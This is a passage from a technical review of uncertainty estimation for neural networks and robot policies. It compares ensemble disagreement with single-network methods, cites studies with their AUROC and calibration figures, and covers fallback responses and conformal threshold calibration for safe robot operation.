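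Within a task, velocity-field disagreement only weakly predicted failure from the starting scene, with an average AUROC of 0.55 after the researchers had added some demonstrations. Action-chunk entropy was near or below chance. No measure based on the starting scene could have predicted every outcome, because 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs with the same starting scene.

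The counts also help explain why sampled-action spread sometimes works. Before the extra training, SmolVLA's sampled actions spread more widely on tasks without demonstrations, and the rank correlation between their entropy and a lack of demonstrations was 0.64. Once every task had some demonstrations, that correlation fell to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for disagreement.

Keller and colleagues wanted to measure the distance from the demonstrations directly, without a second policy:

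1. Run the policy on observations from its training demonstrations and record its hidden values.
2. Rescale these values and do the same for a new observation.
3. Calculate the similarity, k, between the new observation and each recorded one. It is 1 for identical values and approaches zero as they move apart.
4. Calculate how much uncertainty remains after taking all the similar demonstrations into account.

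With one training observation, the last step gives 1 − k² / (1 + λ), where λ is a small constant. Apart from λ, this is the same formula as for disagreement among very wide networks. The method therefore assumes a measure of similarity and directly calculates how much those networks would disagree. It fails if the policy's hidden values don't distinguish a familiar observation from an unfamiliar one.

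One version uses hidden values from the part of the policy that processes images and language, and another uses those from the part that generates actions. To test them on shifted inputs, Keller and colleagues trained new policies on all ten tasks and altered the starting observations in 17 ways. The table gives some of the AUROCs for telling altered from unaltered observations within the same task.

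| Change | Disagreement between two policies | Distance from demonstrations, action version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly reworded | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instruction for objects not in the scene | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Light reduced to 40% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Reported hand position wrong by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Mild noise on both images | 0.59 | 0.59 |

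Over all 17 changes, disagreement averaged 0.80, the image-and-language version 0.81 and the action version 0.86. Predicting failure within a task was a little harder, with AUROCs of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.79 respectively in a related test with altered and unaltered scenes.

The changes that a signal detected most easily were not always the most harmful. Some changes that the action version detected almost perfectly lowered the policy's success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the policy fail completely. Some scene changes that the action version detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points. All of these tests ran in simulation.

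### Random changes to one policy's weights

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also avoided training a second copy. They altered one policy's weights at random and measured disagreement between the altered versions:

1. Add random numbers to selected weight matrices of the policy to make four altered versions. Keep these changes fixed throughout a run.
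2. Give the original and the four altered versions the same observation and the same starting noise.
3. Calculate the variance of each action component over the five versions, then average over the components and the planned steps.
4. Average this score over the last five decisions and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

The robot always carries out the original policy's action. Each random change to a layer's weights is ΔW = σ A Bᵀ / √d, where A and B are narrow random matrices, d is the number of inputs to the layer and σ sets the strength of the change. Narrow matrices need far fewer random numbers than a full one.

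For comparison, Lee and Har measured sampled-action spread by calculating the same variance from five actions of the unaltered policy, changing only the starting noise. They tested both signals on 6,000 simulated runs of a policy called π0.5, with shifts in object position, surroundings or object appearance. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black cup. The table gives AUROCs for separating failed runs from successful ones.

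| Signal | Simulation, average of 12 shifts | Real arm, black cup |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among altered versions | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Distance to clusters of familiar hidden values | 0.625 | 0.822 |

Disagreement had a higher AUROC than the variance of sampled actions under all 12 simulated shifts. Compared with action-chunk entropy, its AUROC was higher under six shifts and lower under the other six. The spread of sampled actions can therefore be a good warning in some settings, and how it is measured matters.

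Random network distillation did best with the black cup but had one of the lowest averages in simulation. The policy had trained on one task with one cup, and Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity and failure may be more closely linked in such a narrow setting. The real-world test had only 30 successful runs and 20 failures. At the chosen thresholds, balanced accuracy was 82.5% for disagreement and 80.0% for the variance of sampled actions, a difference that one more detected failure would explain.

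The strength of the random changes, σ, also has to suit the robot. Lee and Har used σ = 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm. In a preliminary test on the real arm with the green cup, σ = 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The method needs no further training of the policy, but Lee and Har needed runs with known failures to choose σ. They did not compare the method with trained copies.

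### Following a weight error through the flow

Random changes treat many weights alike, although the training data may determine some much better than others. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how uncertain the last layer's weights are and calculates how that uncertainty affects the action.

The method first fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss. Weights that the data determine well get a small variance. Following a weight error through all the steps of the flow is harder. The weights stay the same while the policy generates an action, so the same error acts at every step and its effects add up. An earlier method, BayesDiff, doesn't account for this because it treats the errors at different steps as unrelated.

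Suppose a weight error has a variance of 1 and shifts the velocity by its own size at every step of a ten-step flow. Each step lasts 0.1, so it adds a tenth of the error to the action. After ten steps, the action contains the whole error and has a variance of 1. Treating the errors at different steps as unrelated would give a variance of 0.01 per step, for a total of 0.1. With 100 steps, the total would be only 0.01, although the policy and its data had not changed. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that BayesDiff's variance has this fault in general, with an upper limit proportional to 1/T for T steps.

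Their method corrects this by also tracking the covariance between the action and the weight error. With P for the variance of the action, C for this covariance and Σ for the variance of the weights, each step calculates

new C = AC + BΣ

new P = APAᵀ + ACBᵀ + BCᵀAᵀ + BΣBᵀ

where A describes how the step carries existing differences in the action forward and B how it adds the effect of a weight error. In the example, A is 1 and B is 0.1. The variance then grows from 0.01 after one step to 0.04 after two and 1 after ten, as it should. The alarm uses the resulting variance of the whole planned movement.

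The last layer may receive too little information to reveal an unfamiliar input. When the researchers made instructions vaguer, the policy succeeded less often, but most signals based on that layer hardly changed. So they also gave the uncertainty calculation the policy's internal summaries of the images and instruction, leaving the policy's actions unchanged. Almost all the signals then rose as the instructions became vaguer.

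Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested failure detection on three simulated tasks with small policies, after moving objects or the robot's hand from their usual starting positions. They also tested π0.5 on nine simulated tasks outside its fine-tuning data.

| Signal | Balanced accuracy, small policies | Balanced accuracy, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| Velocity-field disagreement, weights drawn from the fitted Gaussian | 77.2% | 75.7% |
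| Coherent Moment Propagation, better version | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| Velocity-field disagreement, two trained policies | 83.1% | not tested |

Disagreement between two separately trained policies scored about six points higher than the best signals from one policy. Its lead over Coherent Moment Propagation was largest on the task of fitting a nut over a peg, where disagreement scored 82.2% and Coherent Moment Propagation scored 74.0%. Training the policies separately was practical because each had only 29 million weights. The π0.5 result does not include a comparison with a trained ensemble, so how a single policy's signal would compare at that scale is unknown from this result.

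### Missing comparisons

None of these studies compared fine-tuned copies of one large policy with large policies pretrained separately, so they don't show how many failures the copies miss because they share errors. Only Römer and colleagues compared disagreement among trained copies with the spread of sampled actions on a real robot. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues did not test sampled-action spread, and Keller and colleagues left it out of their tests with altered observations. The studies that compared action-chunk entropy and random network distillation with disagreement used those two measures as separate alarms, although *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines them.

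Each network in the chemistry robot's ensemble was a mixture density network with ten components. Jones and colleagues could therefore have compared the spread of a network's components with the disagreement between networks on the same runs, but they report only disagreement.

The tests on large policies also measured whether the robot succeeded, not how large the error in an action was. They show how well a signal ranks situations by risk, but not whether an interval around the predicted movement would contain a movement that works. In the tests on real arms, the researchers scored the alarms but did not let them change what the robot did.

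## Can one network give the same warning at lower cost?

A single network can sometimes match an ensemble. Larger image classifiers have done so under mild shift, and methods that measure how far an input lies from the training data can detect unfamiliar images about as well as ensembles. The evidence is weaker for regression. In a comparison on models of atomic forces, no single-network method matched the ensemble in every test. A plain variance head ranked errors well on familiar molecules but did worst on unfamiliar shapes of ammonia.

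### A larger classifier instead of an ensemble

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue that a larger network can replace an ensemble. They trained an ensemble of four small image classifiers (ResNet-18) and a single network with wider layers. The ensemble labelled 94.26% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly and the wide network 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, the figures were 86.1% and 86.3%. The ensemble and the wide network also had nearly identical Brier scores on both sets.

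They then measured how much each model improved on a single ResNet-18, image by image. The two models' improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the newer ones. Some correlation is inevitable, because both models had the most room to improve on the images that ResNet-18 got most wrong. But the improvements were about as similar as those of two equally accurate ensembles or two equally accurate single networks, so ensembling did not seem to help on different images than a single network did.

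The link to disagreement comes from an identity. Measure a classifier's uncertainty as U = 1 − Σ p², where the sum runs over its class probabilities. Then

U of the ensemble = average U of the members + variance of their probabilities

Suppose one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so its uncertainty is 0.42. The difference between 0.42 and 0.34, which is 0.08, is the variance. The ensemble's Brier score is also better than the average of its members' scores by 0.08.

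Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps detect shift beyond what the members' average uncertainty already shows, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones overall, but among images with equal average uncertainty it was nearly the same for both groups, differing by about 1% in their main examples. The extra disagreement therefore came with extra uncertainty in the individual members, which a single network could also have reported.

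Abe and colleagues also compared performance on familiar and shifted data across hundreds of models. A single network's score on familiar images largely predicted its score on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend in accuracy, negative log-likelihood and Brier score. The ensembles' advantage under shift was about as large as expected from their higher performance on familiar images.

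Their clearest results come from mild shifts, where the classes stay the same and only the source of the photographs changes. Results on artificially damaged images were less consistent, and disagreement rose noticeably in a few cases, such as one type of network under the heaviest noise. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, a wider network was no better calibrated under medium or heavy damage, although they did not match its accuracy to the ensemble's. A larger network may therefore be able to replace an ensemble on new photographs of familiar objects, but it may not be able to on damaged images.

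Disagreement can also separate uncertainty caused by ambiguous inputs from uncertainty caused by too little training data, which the entropy of a single classifier's predictions mixes together. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues used networks' uncertainty to select which handwritten digits a person should label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by the entropy of a single network's predictions never raised its accuracy above about 50%, because this method kept picking ambiguous digits. Selecting by an ensemble's mutual information, which measures disagreement among its members, worked much better.

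### Does the result extend to regression?

A classifier's probabilities give both its prediction and its uncertainty. A regression network with a variance head outputs the two separately, so the means predicted by ensemble members can diverge while their predicted variances stay the same.

Abe and colleagues' only regression example is a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model with an exact formula for its uncertainty, rather than a neural network. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5, then examined inputs between −5 and 0. At the same level of noise, the variance due to lack of data was much higher on the new inputs. They use this example to show how an ideal model behaves and how their classifier ensembles fell short.

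Regression ensembles may come closer to this ideal. In Blørstad and colleagues' test on house values, the deep ensemble's disagreement rose far more under shift than its predicted variance did. They did not compare houses with equal predicted variance, so this is only indirect evidence. A direct test would be to enlarge a single regression network that has a variance head until its errors matched an ensemble's, then compare the two models' coverage on shifted inputs.

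Part of the objection still applies, because averaging can raise coverage without improving the uncertainty estimate. A regression ensemble's squared error is lower than the average squared error of its members by exactly the amount of their disagreement. A larger network might provide the same gain in accuracy.

### Dropout at test time

The cheapest way to imitate an ensemble is to make one network vary. Dropout does this in three steps:

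1. During training, set each hidden value to zero with probability p, and divide the remaining values by 1 − p.
2. In use, leave dropout on and run the same input several times.
3. Treat the runs as ensemble members and calculate the variance of their means.

If dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, with values hᵢ and output weights wᵢ, the variance of the predicted mean is

p / (1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²hᵢ²

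Suppose a network adds up 100 hidden values of 1, each with a weight of 0.1, to predict 10. The variance of this prediction under dropout is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1 and 1.0 at a rate of 0.5. Flögel and colleagues trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 and measured variance at 0.5. In this example, that change would raise the variance ninefold without adding any information about the input.

The formula has no term for the number of training examples near the input. An unfamiliar input gets a low variance if it produces small hidden values, and more training data doesn't necessarily reduce the variance on a familiar one. Dropout can still be useful, as in Flögel and colleagues' pedestrian tests, but its success depends on how the network represents the input and on the dropout rate the engineer chooses.

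### Evidential regression

Evidential regression, a method from 2020, needs only one run. The network predicts a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian instead of a single value for each. It has four outputs: γ is the predicted mean, ν determines how certain that mean is, and α and β describe the noise variance. The two kinds of uncertainty are

aleatoric = β / (α − 1)

epistemic = β / (ν(α − 1))

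The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by ν. The variance of an average of independent measurements is likewise the variance of one measurement divided by the number of measurements, so ν acts like the number of observations that support the prediction.

The trouble is that the data do not determine ν. The likelihood used in training depends on ν and β only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 2, these three settings give every outcome the same probability:

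| ν | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

The total is 2 in each row, but the network could call nearly all of it noise or nearly all of it ignorance. A penalty in the loss makes the choice:

λ × |y − γ| × (2ν + α)

Among settings with the same likelihood, this penalty is lowest when ν is smallest. Training can therefore push ν towards zero wherever there is an error, even on familiar inputs with plenty of data, and β shrinks with it. This fits the results of Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, where training drove ν, β and α − 1 towards zero and often became numerically unstable. The uncertainties on familiar molecules ranged over eight orders of magnitude.

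As with a variance head, training does not control the outputs on unfamiliar inputs, so ν need not fall there.

### Distance from the training features

Feature density measures unfamiliarity directly:

1. Train a network as usual and record the values in its last hidden layer, called features, for every training example.
2. Fit one or more Gaussians to these features.
3. For a new input, calculate the negative log of the density that the Gaussians give its features. A high value means that few training examples had similar features.

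These Gaussians describe familiar inputs, unlike those in a mixture density network, which describe possible outcomes. So a scene that allows passing on either the left or the right does not raise the signal if the training data contain many such scenes.

The method fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, a problem known as representation collapse, which Mukhoti and colleagues call feature collapse. To prevent it, they combine residual connections, which add each layer's input x to its output to give x + g(x), with spectral normalisation, which limits how much g can stretch distances. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.5, two inputs that are 1 unit apart will be between 0.5 and 1.5 units apart after the layer. The inputs can't merge, but ten such layers could still reduce the distance between them to about 0.001.

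The table gives Mukhoti and colleagues' AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet-O contains images of objects outside ImageNet's classes. The ensembles had five networks in the CIFAR tests and three in the ImageNet tests.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Single network, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information | Feature density |
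|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O (ResNet-50) | 0.514 | 0.624 | 0.713 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O (VGG-16) | 0.507 | 0.606 | 0.543 |

Feature density beat the ensemble in the first three rows. It did worse than the ensemble with VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, which suggests that how well it works depends on the network's structure. The ensembles also classified familiar images slightly more accurately, for example 82.8% against 81.0% on CIFAR-100.

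These are classification tests, and results in regression vary more. When Gustafsson and colleagues rejected images with unusual hidden values, coverage improved greatly for cell counts but hardly at all for heart volume. A related measure for robot policies, from Keller and colleagues, did better than disagreement between two policies. A density also has no units of error, whereas a planner needs a distance in metres. An engineer can convert a density into a distance only with inputs whose errors are known.

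### Putting the density into the variance

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, build the conversion into the network. If z is the vector of features and p(z) their density, the predicted variance is

σ² = 1 / (2 p(z) exp(a(z)))

where a(z) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The density cancels out of the formula for the mean. If it falls by a factor of 100 and a(z) stays the same, the standard deviation grows tenfold and the prediction doesn't change.

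The network first trains with an ordinary variance head. Its hidden layers then stay fixed while a density model learns the distribution of the features. Finally, the output layer trains again with the density in the formula. Bui and Liu prove that the variance grows without limit as the features move infinitely far from the training features. The proof does not cover unfamiliar inputs whose features are close to the training features.

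They tested the method on estimating depth from photographs. They trained the networks on 27,000 indoor images and tested them on three sets: indoor images, indoor images with noise designed to raise the error, and outdoor driving scenes. The ratio of the root mean squared error to the square root of the average predicted variance shows whether the predicted uncertainty was the right size. The ideal ratio is 1, and a higher one means the variance was too small.

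| Method | Indoor | Indoor with noise | Outdoor | Outdoor negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with variance head | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 11.8 |
| Dropout | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Evidential regression | 0.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 30.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Density-Regression | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

Density-Regression did as well as the ensemble outdoors and much better than the variance head. But its error grew about tenfold from indoor to outdoor scenes, while its predicted standard deviation grew less than fourfold. Evidential regression had about the right average variance on the noisy images, but its negative log-likelihood was 13.3, compared with −2.0 for the variance head. So it probably gave small variances to many of the pixels it got most wrong.

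Density-Regression and the ensemble were closer on two smaller tests. When trained to predict the quality of red wines and tested on white ones, they had almost the same scores. On temperature forecasts for a different weather station, Density-Regression had a calibration error of 0.23 and the ensemble 0.25, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. Dropout had the best negative log-likelihood. Density-Regression's error rose from 0.08 to 0.14 at the new station, but its average predicted standard deviation stayed at 0.09, so its uncertainty gave no overall warning of the shift.

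### Directions the data left undetermined

Curvature methods estimate which changes to a trained network's weights would leave its fit to the training data almost unchanged. If such a change would alter the prediction for a new input, the training data do not determine that prediction. The Laplace approximation treats the weights as a Gaussian centred on their trained values, which gives

variance of the predicted mean = gᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g

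Here g is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, H is the curvature of the loss summed over the training data, and λ sets how far the weights could plausibly vary without any data.

The linear model with three weights shows what this adds. Its training inputs were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the data did not determine the third weight. The example uses a noise variance of 0.09 and a starting variance of 0.25 (λ = 4).

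| Input | Disagreement from random starts | Laplace variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.13 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0 | 13.2 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 2.25 | 2.38 |

The Laplace variance is large for an input in a new direction. It is also large for an input far away in a familiar direction, where the ensemble's members all agreed. But the variance depends on λ, which the engineer must still choose, just as the ensemble's disagreement depended on the starting variance.

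For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify it. Some use only the last layer, which makes them vulnerable to representation collapse in the earlier layers. SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection) keeps a compressed record of the directions that the training data constrain most, then measures how much of a new input's gradient lies outside those directions.

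All these versions describe small changes around one trained solution and give little information about the different solutions that other random starts would reach. In Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues' robot tests, two separately trained policies detected failures better than signals based on the curvature of a single policy.

### A direct comparison on atomic forces

Tan and colleagues compared an ensemble to three single-network methods: a variance head, evidential regression, and a Gaussian mixture fitted to 128 features. Their networks predict the energy of a group of atoms from the atoms' positions, and the slope of the energy gives the force on each atom. The correct forces come from quantum-mechanical calculations with almost no noise, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic.

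The in-distribution test used ten small organic molecules, with training and test shapes drawn from the same simulations. For ammonia, the networks were trained on 78 shapes with energies up to 5 kcal/mol and tested on 200 shapes with energies up to 100 kcal/mol. For silica glass, they were trained on 1,590 699-atom structures and tested on 402 structures with much higher energies and forces.

The AUROC in the table measures how well uncertainty separates shapes with force errors above the median from those with errors below it. Tan and colleagues also used each method's networks to simulate ammonia and counted a simulation as unstable if atoms collided, flew apart or reached an impossible energy. They then used each method to choose 40 additional shapes, in two rounds, by searching for high uncertainty.

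| Method | AUROC, familiar molecules | Stable ammonia simulations | Gain after 40 more shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.79 | 50% | 30 to 40 points |
| Variance head | 0.84 | 25% | 30 to 40 points |
| Evidential regression | 0.86 | 42% | 30 to 40 points |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0.75 | 33% | 52 points |

On familiar molecules, evidential regression did best on three of the four uncertainty measures, and the variance head ranked errors better than the ensemble. On unfamiliar ammonia shapes, however, the ensemble and the Gaussian mixture beat evidential regression and the variance head on all four measures, and the variance head always came last. We would expect this if the variance head had learned where errors occurred in the training data and had no data to learn from elsewhere.

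The silica results were less clear. All four methods ranked errors fairly well, and which was best depended on the measure. Evidential regression was arguably the worst. After one round of additional data, the ensemble's simulations stayed stable for much longer, while the mixture's improved less. Both got worse after the second round, even though their errors on the test structures had fallen. Simulations with the variance head never lasted more than one picosecond, and those with evidential regression did not improve.

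The simulation results depend on the accuracy of the predicted forces as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates. An ensemble averages several predictions of each force, and it had the lowest force error on the familiar molecules, so its simulations could be more stable even if its disagreement were useless as a measure of uncertainty. After the additional training, only the ensemble accurately predicted the energy needed to turn an ammonia molecule inside out, but averaging could also explain this. The rankings on unfamiliar ammonia shapes are therefore stronger evidence about uncertainty, but Tan and colleagues found those shapes by searching for high uncertainty in preliminary runs, which may have favoured some methods.

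### Training, memory and run time

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much of almost every computing resource as one network. Tan and colleagues measured roughly five times the training time and graphics memory. The substitutes for an ensemble differ in which resources they save.

| Method | Training | Storage | Work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Five networks | Five networks | Five runs |
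| Dropout | One network | One network | One run per sample |
| Evidential regression | One network | One network with two more outputs than a variance head | One run |
| Feature density | One network, then one run over the training data | One network and the Gaussians | One run and a density |
| Density-Regression | One network, a density model, then the output layer again | One network and the density model | One run and a density |
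| Laplace or SCOD | One network, then its curvature on the training data | One network and a curvature summary | One run, usually with gradients |

The Gaussians are usually small. One with 128 features needs about 8,400 numbers. But the size grows with the square of the number of features. A classifier with 2,048 features and a separate Gaussian for each of 1,000 classes would need about 2.1 billion numbers, far more than the number of weights in most image networks. Bui and Liu's complete model was about a quarter of the size of their ensemble and ran about five times as fast.

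Mukhoti and colleagues timed four methods on a task that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. A single network took 275 milliseconds, feature density took 264, an ensemble of three networks took 876, and dropout with five runs took 1,577. Feature density added no measurable delay, while dropout took more than five times as long as a single network. Dropout needs less training time and storage than an ensemble, but that doesn't help when the main limit is the speed of a robot's onboard computer. If that computer can run several networks in parallel, an ensemble's delay can be reduced, though its total computation stays the same.

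## How does a robot turn disagreement into a safe action?

When its networks disagree, a robot can slow down, leave more room, switch to another controller or ask a person for help. Each response is safe only if the robot has a fallback that still works when the predictions fail, such as a clear place to stop or a controller that doesn't use the networks. Engineers usually use familiar data to set how much disagreement triggers a response, so the false-alarm rate may change in new conditions.

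### From prediction to response

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, built the whole chain for a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. Ten small networks predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14 positions. About five times a second, the car does the following:

1. Average the ten predictions and calculate their covariance matrix, dividing by nine.
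2. Find the variance in the direction in which the predictions differ most.
3. Compare it with a threshold of 0.012, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 centimetres.
4. Below the threshold, plan around the average predicted path. Above it, ignore the prediction and avoid every point the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 metres per second.

The area to avoid is 9 metres across after one second, wider than the 7.2-metre road. A car that always planned this way had no collisions but consistently failed to reach its goal.

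In ten test runs the pedestrian crossed normally, and in ten others turned after 1.3 seconds and ran at the car. A car that relied only on the average prediction reached its goal in seven of the normal runs but could not avoid the running pedestrian. With switching, the car reached its goal in six of the normal runs and had no collisions. Each time the pedestrian turned, the alarm missed the first two checks and came about half a second late. A car at its starting speed of 10 metres per second travels about 5 metres in that time.

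Contreras and colleagues' fallback needs a correct limit on the pedestrian's speed. Other responses have their own requirements.

| Response | Works only if |
|---|---|
| Slow down | Lower speed reduces the danger, and braking doesn't create another one |
| Widen the safety margin | A path still exists with the wider margin |
| Switch controller | The second controller doesn't use the failed predictions and can reach safety from the robot's current state |
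| Ask a person | The person is paying attention and has time to respond |

Worst-case planning, which Filos and colleagues tested, needs no threshold, but it needs a plan that every network rates as acceptable. Very wide margins can leave a robot with no path, a problem *CoCoNav* (2026) describes for robots in crowds. The robot in that paper brakes if neither its normal plan nor its backup plan passes a safety check.

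Even stopping can be unsafe. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) gives the example of a drone that must not land on a busy road. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) suggests safer destinations, such as empty flat roofs for drones and vacant road shoulders for cars, but the robot must still be able to reach them when the alarm goes off.

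*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that plans a fallback before it is needed. At every step, the controller finds a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback must reach a safe state using only measurements that don't depend on the vision network, such as speed. In a simulated road crossing, a drone using this controller slowed down until it found a fallback that would land on the far side. A version that looked for a landing place only after its vision failed landed on the road. The drone had a perfect alarm for vision failures, so this test covered only the fallback.

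### The sampling error of five members

Real alarms are imperfect, partly because a small ensemble measures disagreement poorly. Suppose σ² is the variance of predictions across infinitely many networks trained the same way, and s² is the sample variance of five such networks' predictions, computed with a divisor of four. If the five predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, 4s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. This quantity has a 5% chance of falling below 0.71, so s² is less than 18% of σ² on about one input in twenty.

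| Members (M) | One estimate in 20 is below | One estimate in 20 is above | Average estimate if dividing by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% of the true variance | 300% | 67% |
| 5 | 18% | 237% | 80% |
| 10 | 37% | 188% | 90% |
| 20 | 53% | 159% | 95% |

If an input's true variance is twice the threshold, an ensemble of five networks fails to raise the alarm 26% of the time, and an ensemble of ten fails 12% of the time. Checking the next frame helps little, because the same networks receive nearly the same input and make nearly the same predictions.

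Dividing by five instead of four also makes the estimate a fifth too low on average. The error matters if the threshold comes from a program that divides by four, or if the robot adds disagreement to another variance.

### Why false alarms add up

Suppose 1% of familiar frames exceed the threshold and the robot checks ten frames a second. On average, it gets a false alarm every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. A robot that braked each time would be useless, and a person asked for help that often would soon stop taking the requests seriously.

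An engineer could require three high frames in a row before raising an alarm. Video frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a high frame is likely to be followed by another. If 1% of frames are high and each has a 90% chance of being followed by another, false alarms occur about every two minutes. If frames were independent, the chance of three high frames in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and a false alarm would occur about every 28 hours. The rule also delays every correct alarm by at least 0.2 seconds.

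Contreras and colleagues' test of a larger predictor, Trajectron++, shows how false alarms add up over an encounter. The signal was the average variance inside one model's mixture, not disagreement among networks. They set a threshold that about 4% of familiar time steps should exceed, then flagged a pedestrian's whole trajectory if any step exceeded it. This flagged 13.9% of 6,230 normal trajectories. If the steps were independent, a pedestrian visible for all 41 steps would have had an 81% chance of being flagged. Many trajectories were shorter, which lowers the chance of a flag, but correlation between steps probably also explains part of the difference.

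Controlling false alarms per run is often more useful. Römer and colleagues took the highest score from each calibration run and set the threshold so that 90% of these scores fell below it. In testing, 81% of successful runs passed without an alarm, somewhat short of the 90% target. A single threshold can also suit one part of a task better than another. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses thresholds that change during the run, because its uncertainty scores are often lowest at the start. It raises an alarm only if both the observation and the action scores are high.

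### Conformal calibration and its assumption

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Contreras and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Take one random moment from each of N familiar trajectories and leave it out of training.
2. Calculate the disagreement at each of these moments and sort the values from lowest to highest.
3. Use the K-th value as the threshold.

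If the N calibration values and a new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new value is equally likely to have any of N + 1 ranks. Leaving ties aside,

chance of a false alarm = (N + 1 − K) / (N + 1)

With N = 100 and K = 97, this is 4/101, or about 4%. The calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the networks. The lowest false-alarm rate that N values can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so a rate of 1% requires at least 99 independent trajectories.

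The 4% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration values, the actual false-alarm rate is between about 1.4% and 7.6% for 90% of sets. With 1,000 values, Contreras and colleagues calculate that it is between 3% and 5% for about 90% of sets. They measured 12 false alarms in 270 checks, or 4.4%.

They took only one calibration moment from each trajectory because neighbouring moments are correlated, which would break exchangeability. However, they trained the networks on the rest of those trajectories, which included almost the same movement a fraction of a second earlier and later. The networks may therefore have disagreed less at the calibration moments than they would about a new pedestrian.

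When conditions change, the new value is no longer equally likely to have any rank, so the guarantee no longer holds. If disagreement is generally higher in a new city, a threshold set for 4% false alarms could flag half of all ordinary scenes. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) applies conformal methods to damaged robots and, for this reason, limits its guarantee to robots whose damage is within the range of its source population. Intervals can fail for the same reason. In tests by Gustafsson and colleagues, their coverage fell below the calibrated level on shifted images.

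The guarantee in Contreras and colleagues' method covers only false alarms. It does not limit how often the alarm misses an unfamiliar scene, and a random number would satisfy it just as well as disagreement. To limit missed alarms, an engineer needs examples of failures. Sinha and colleagues recorded the first moment in each calibration run when the perception error exceeded its limit. For a chosen risk δ and A recorded failures, they prove that

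chance of missing a failure ≤ δ + 1/(A + 1) + D

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the calibration and deployment conditions give to any event. With δ = 0.05, 49 failures and no shift, the limit is 7%. If D is 0.3, it rises to 37%, and engineers usually can't calculate D for conditions they have not yet met.

The method was tested on a simulated aircraft that taxied using a vision network trained only on clear mornings. The alarm used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, not disagreement. It was calibrated on 100 runs in varied weather and tested on 900 more with the same mix. The share of missed failures stayed below the limit at every setting. With a total risk limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. The guarantee held because the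 calibration runs included the weather that the vision network had never seen.

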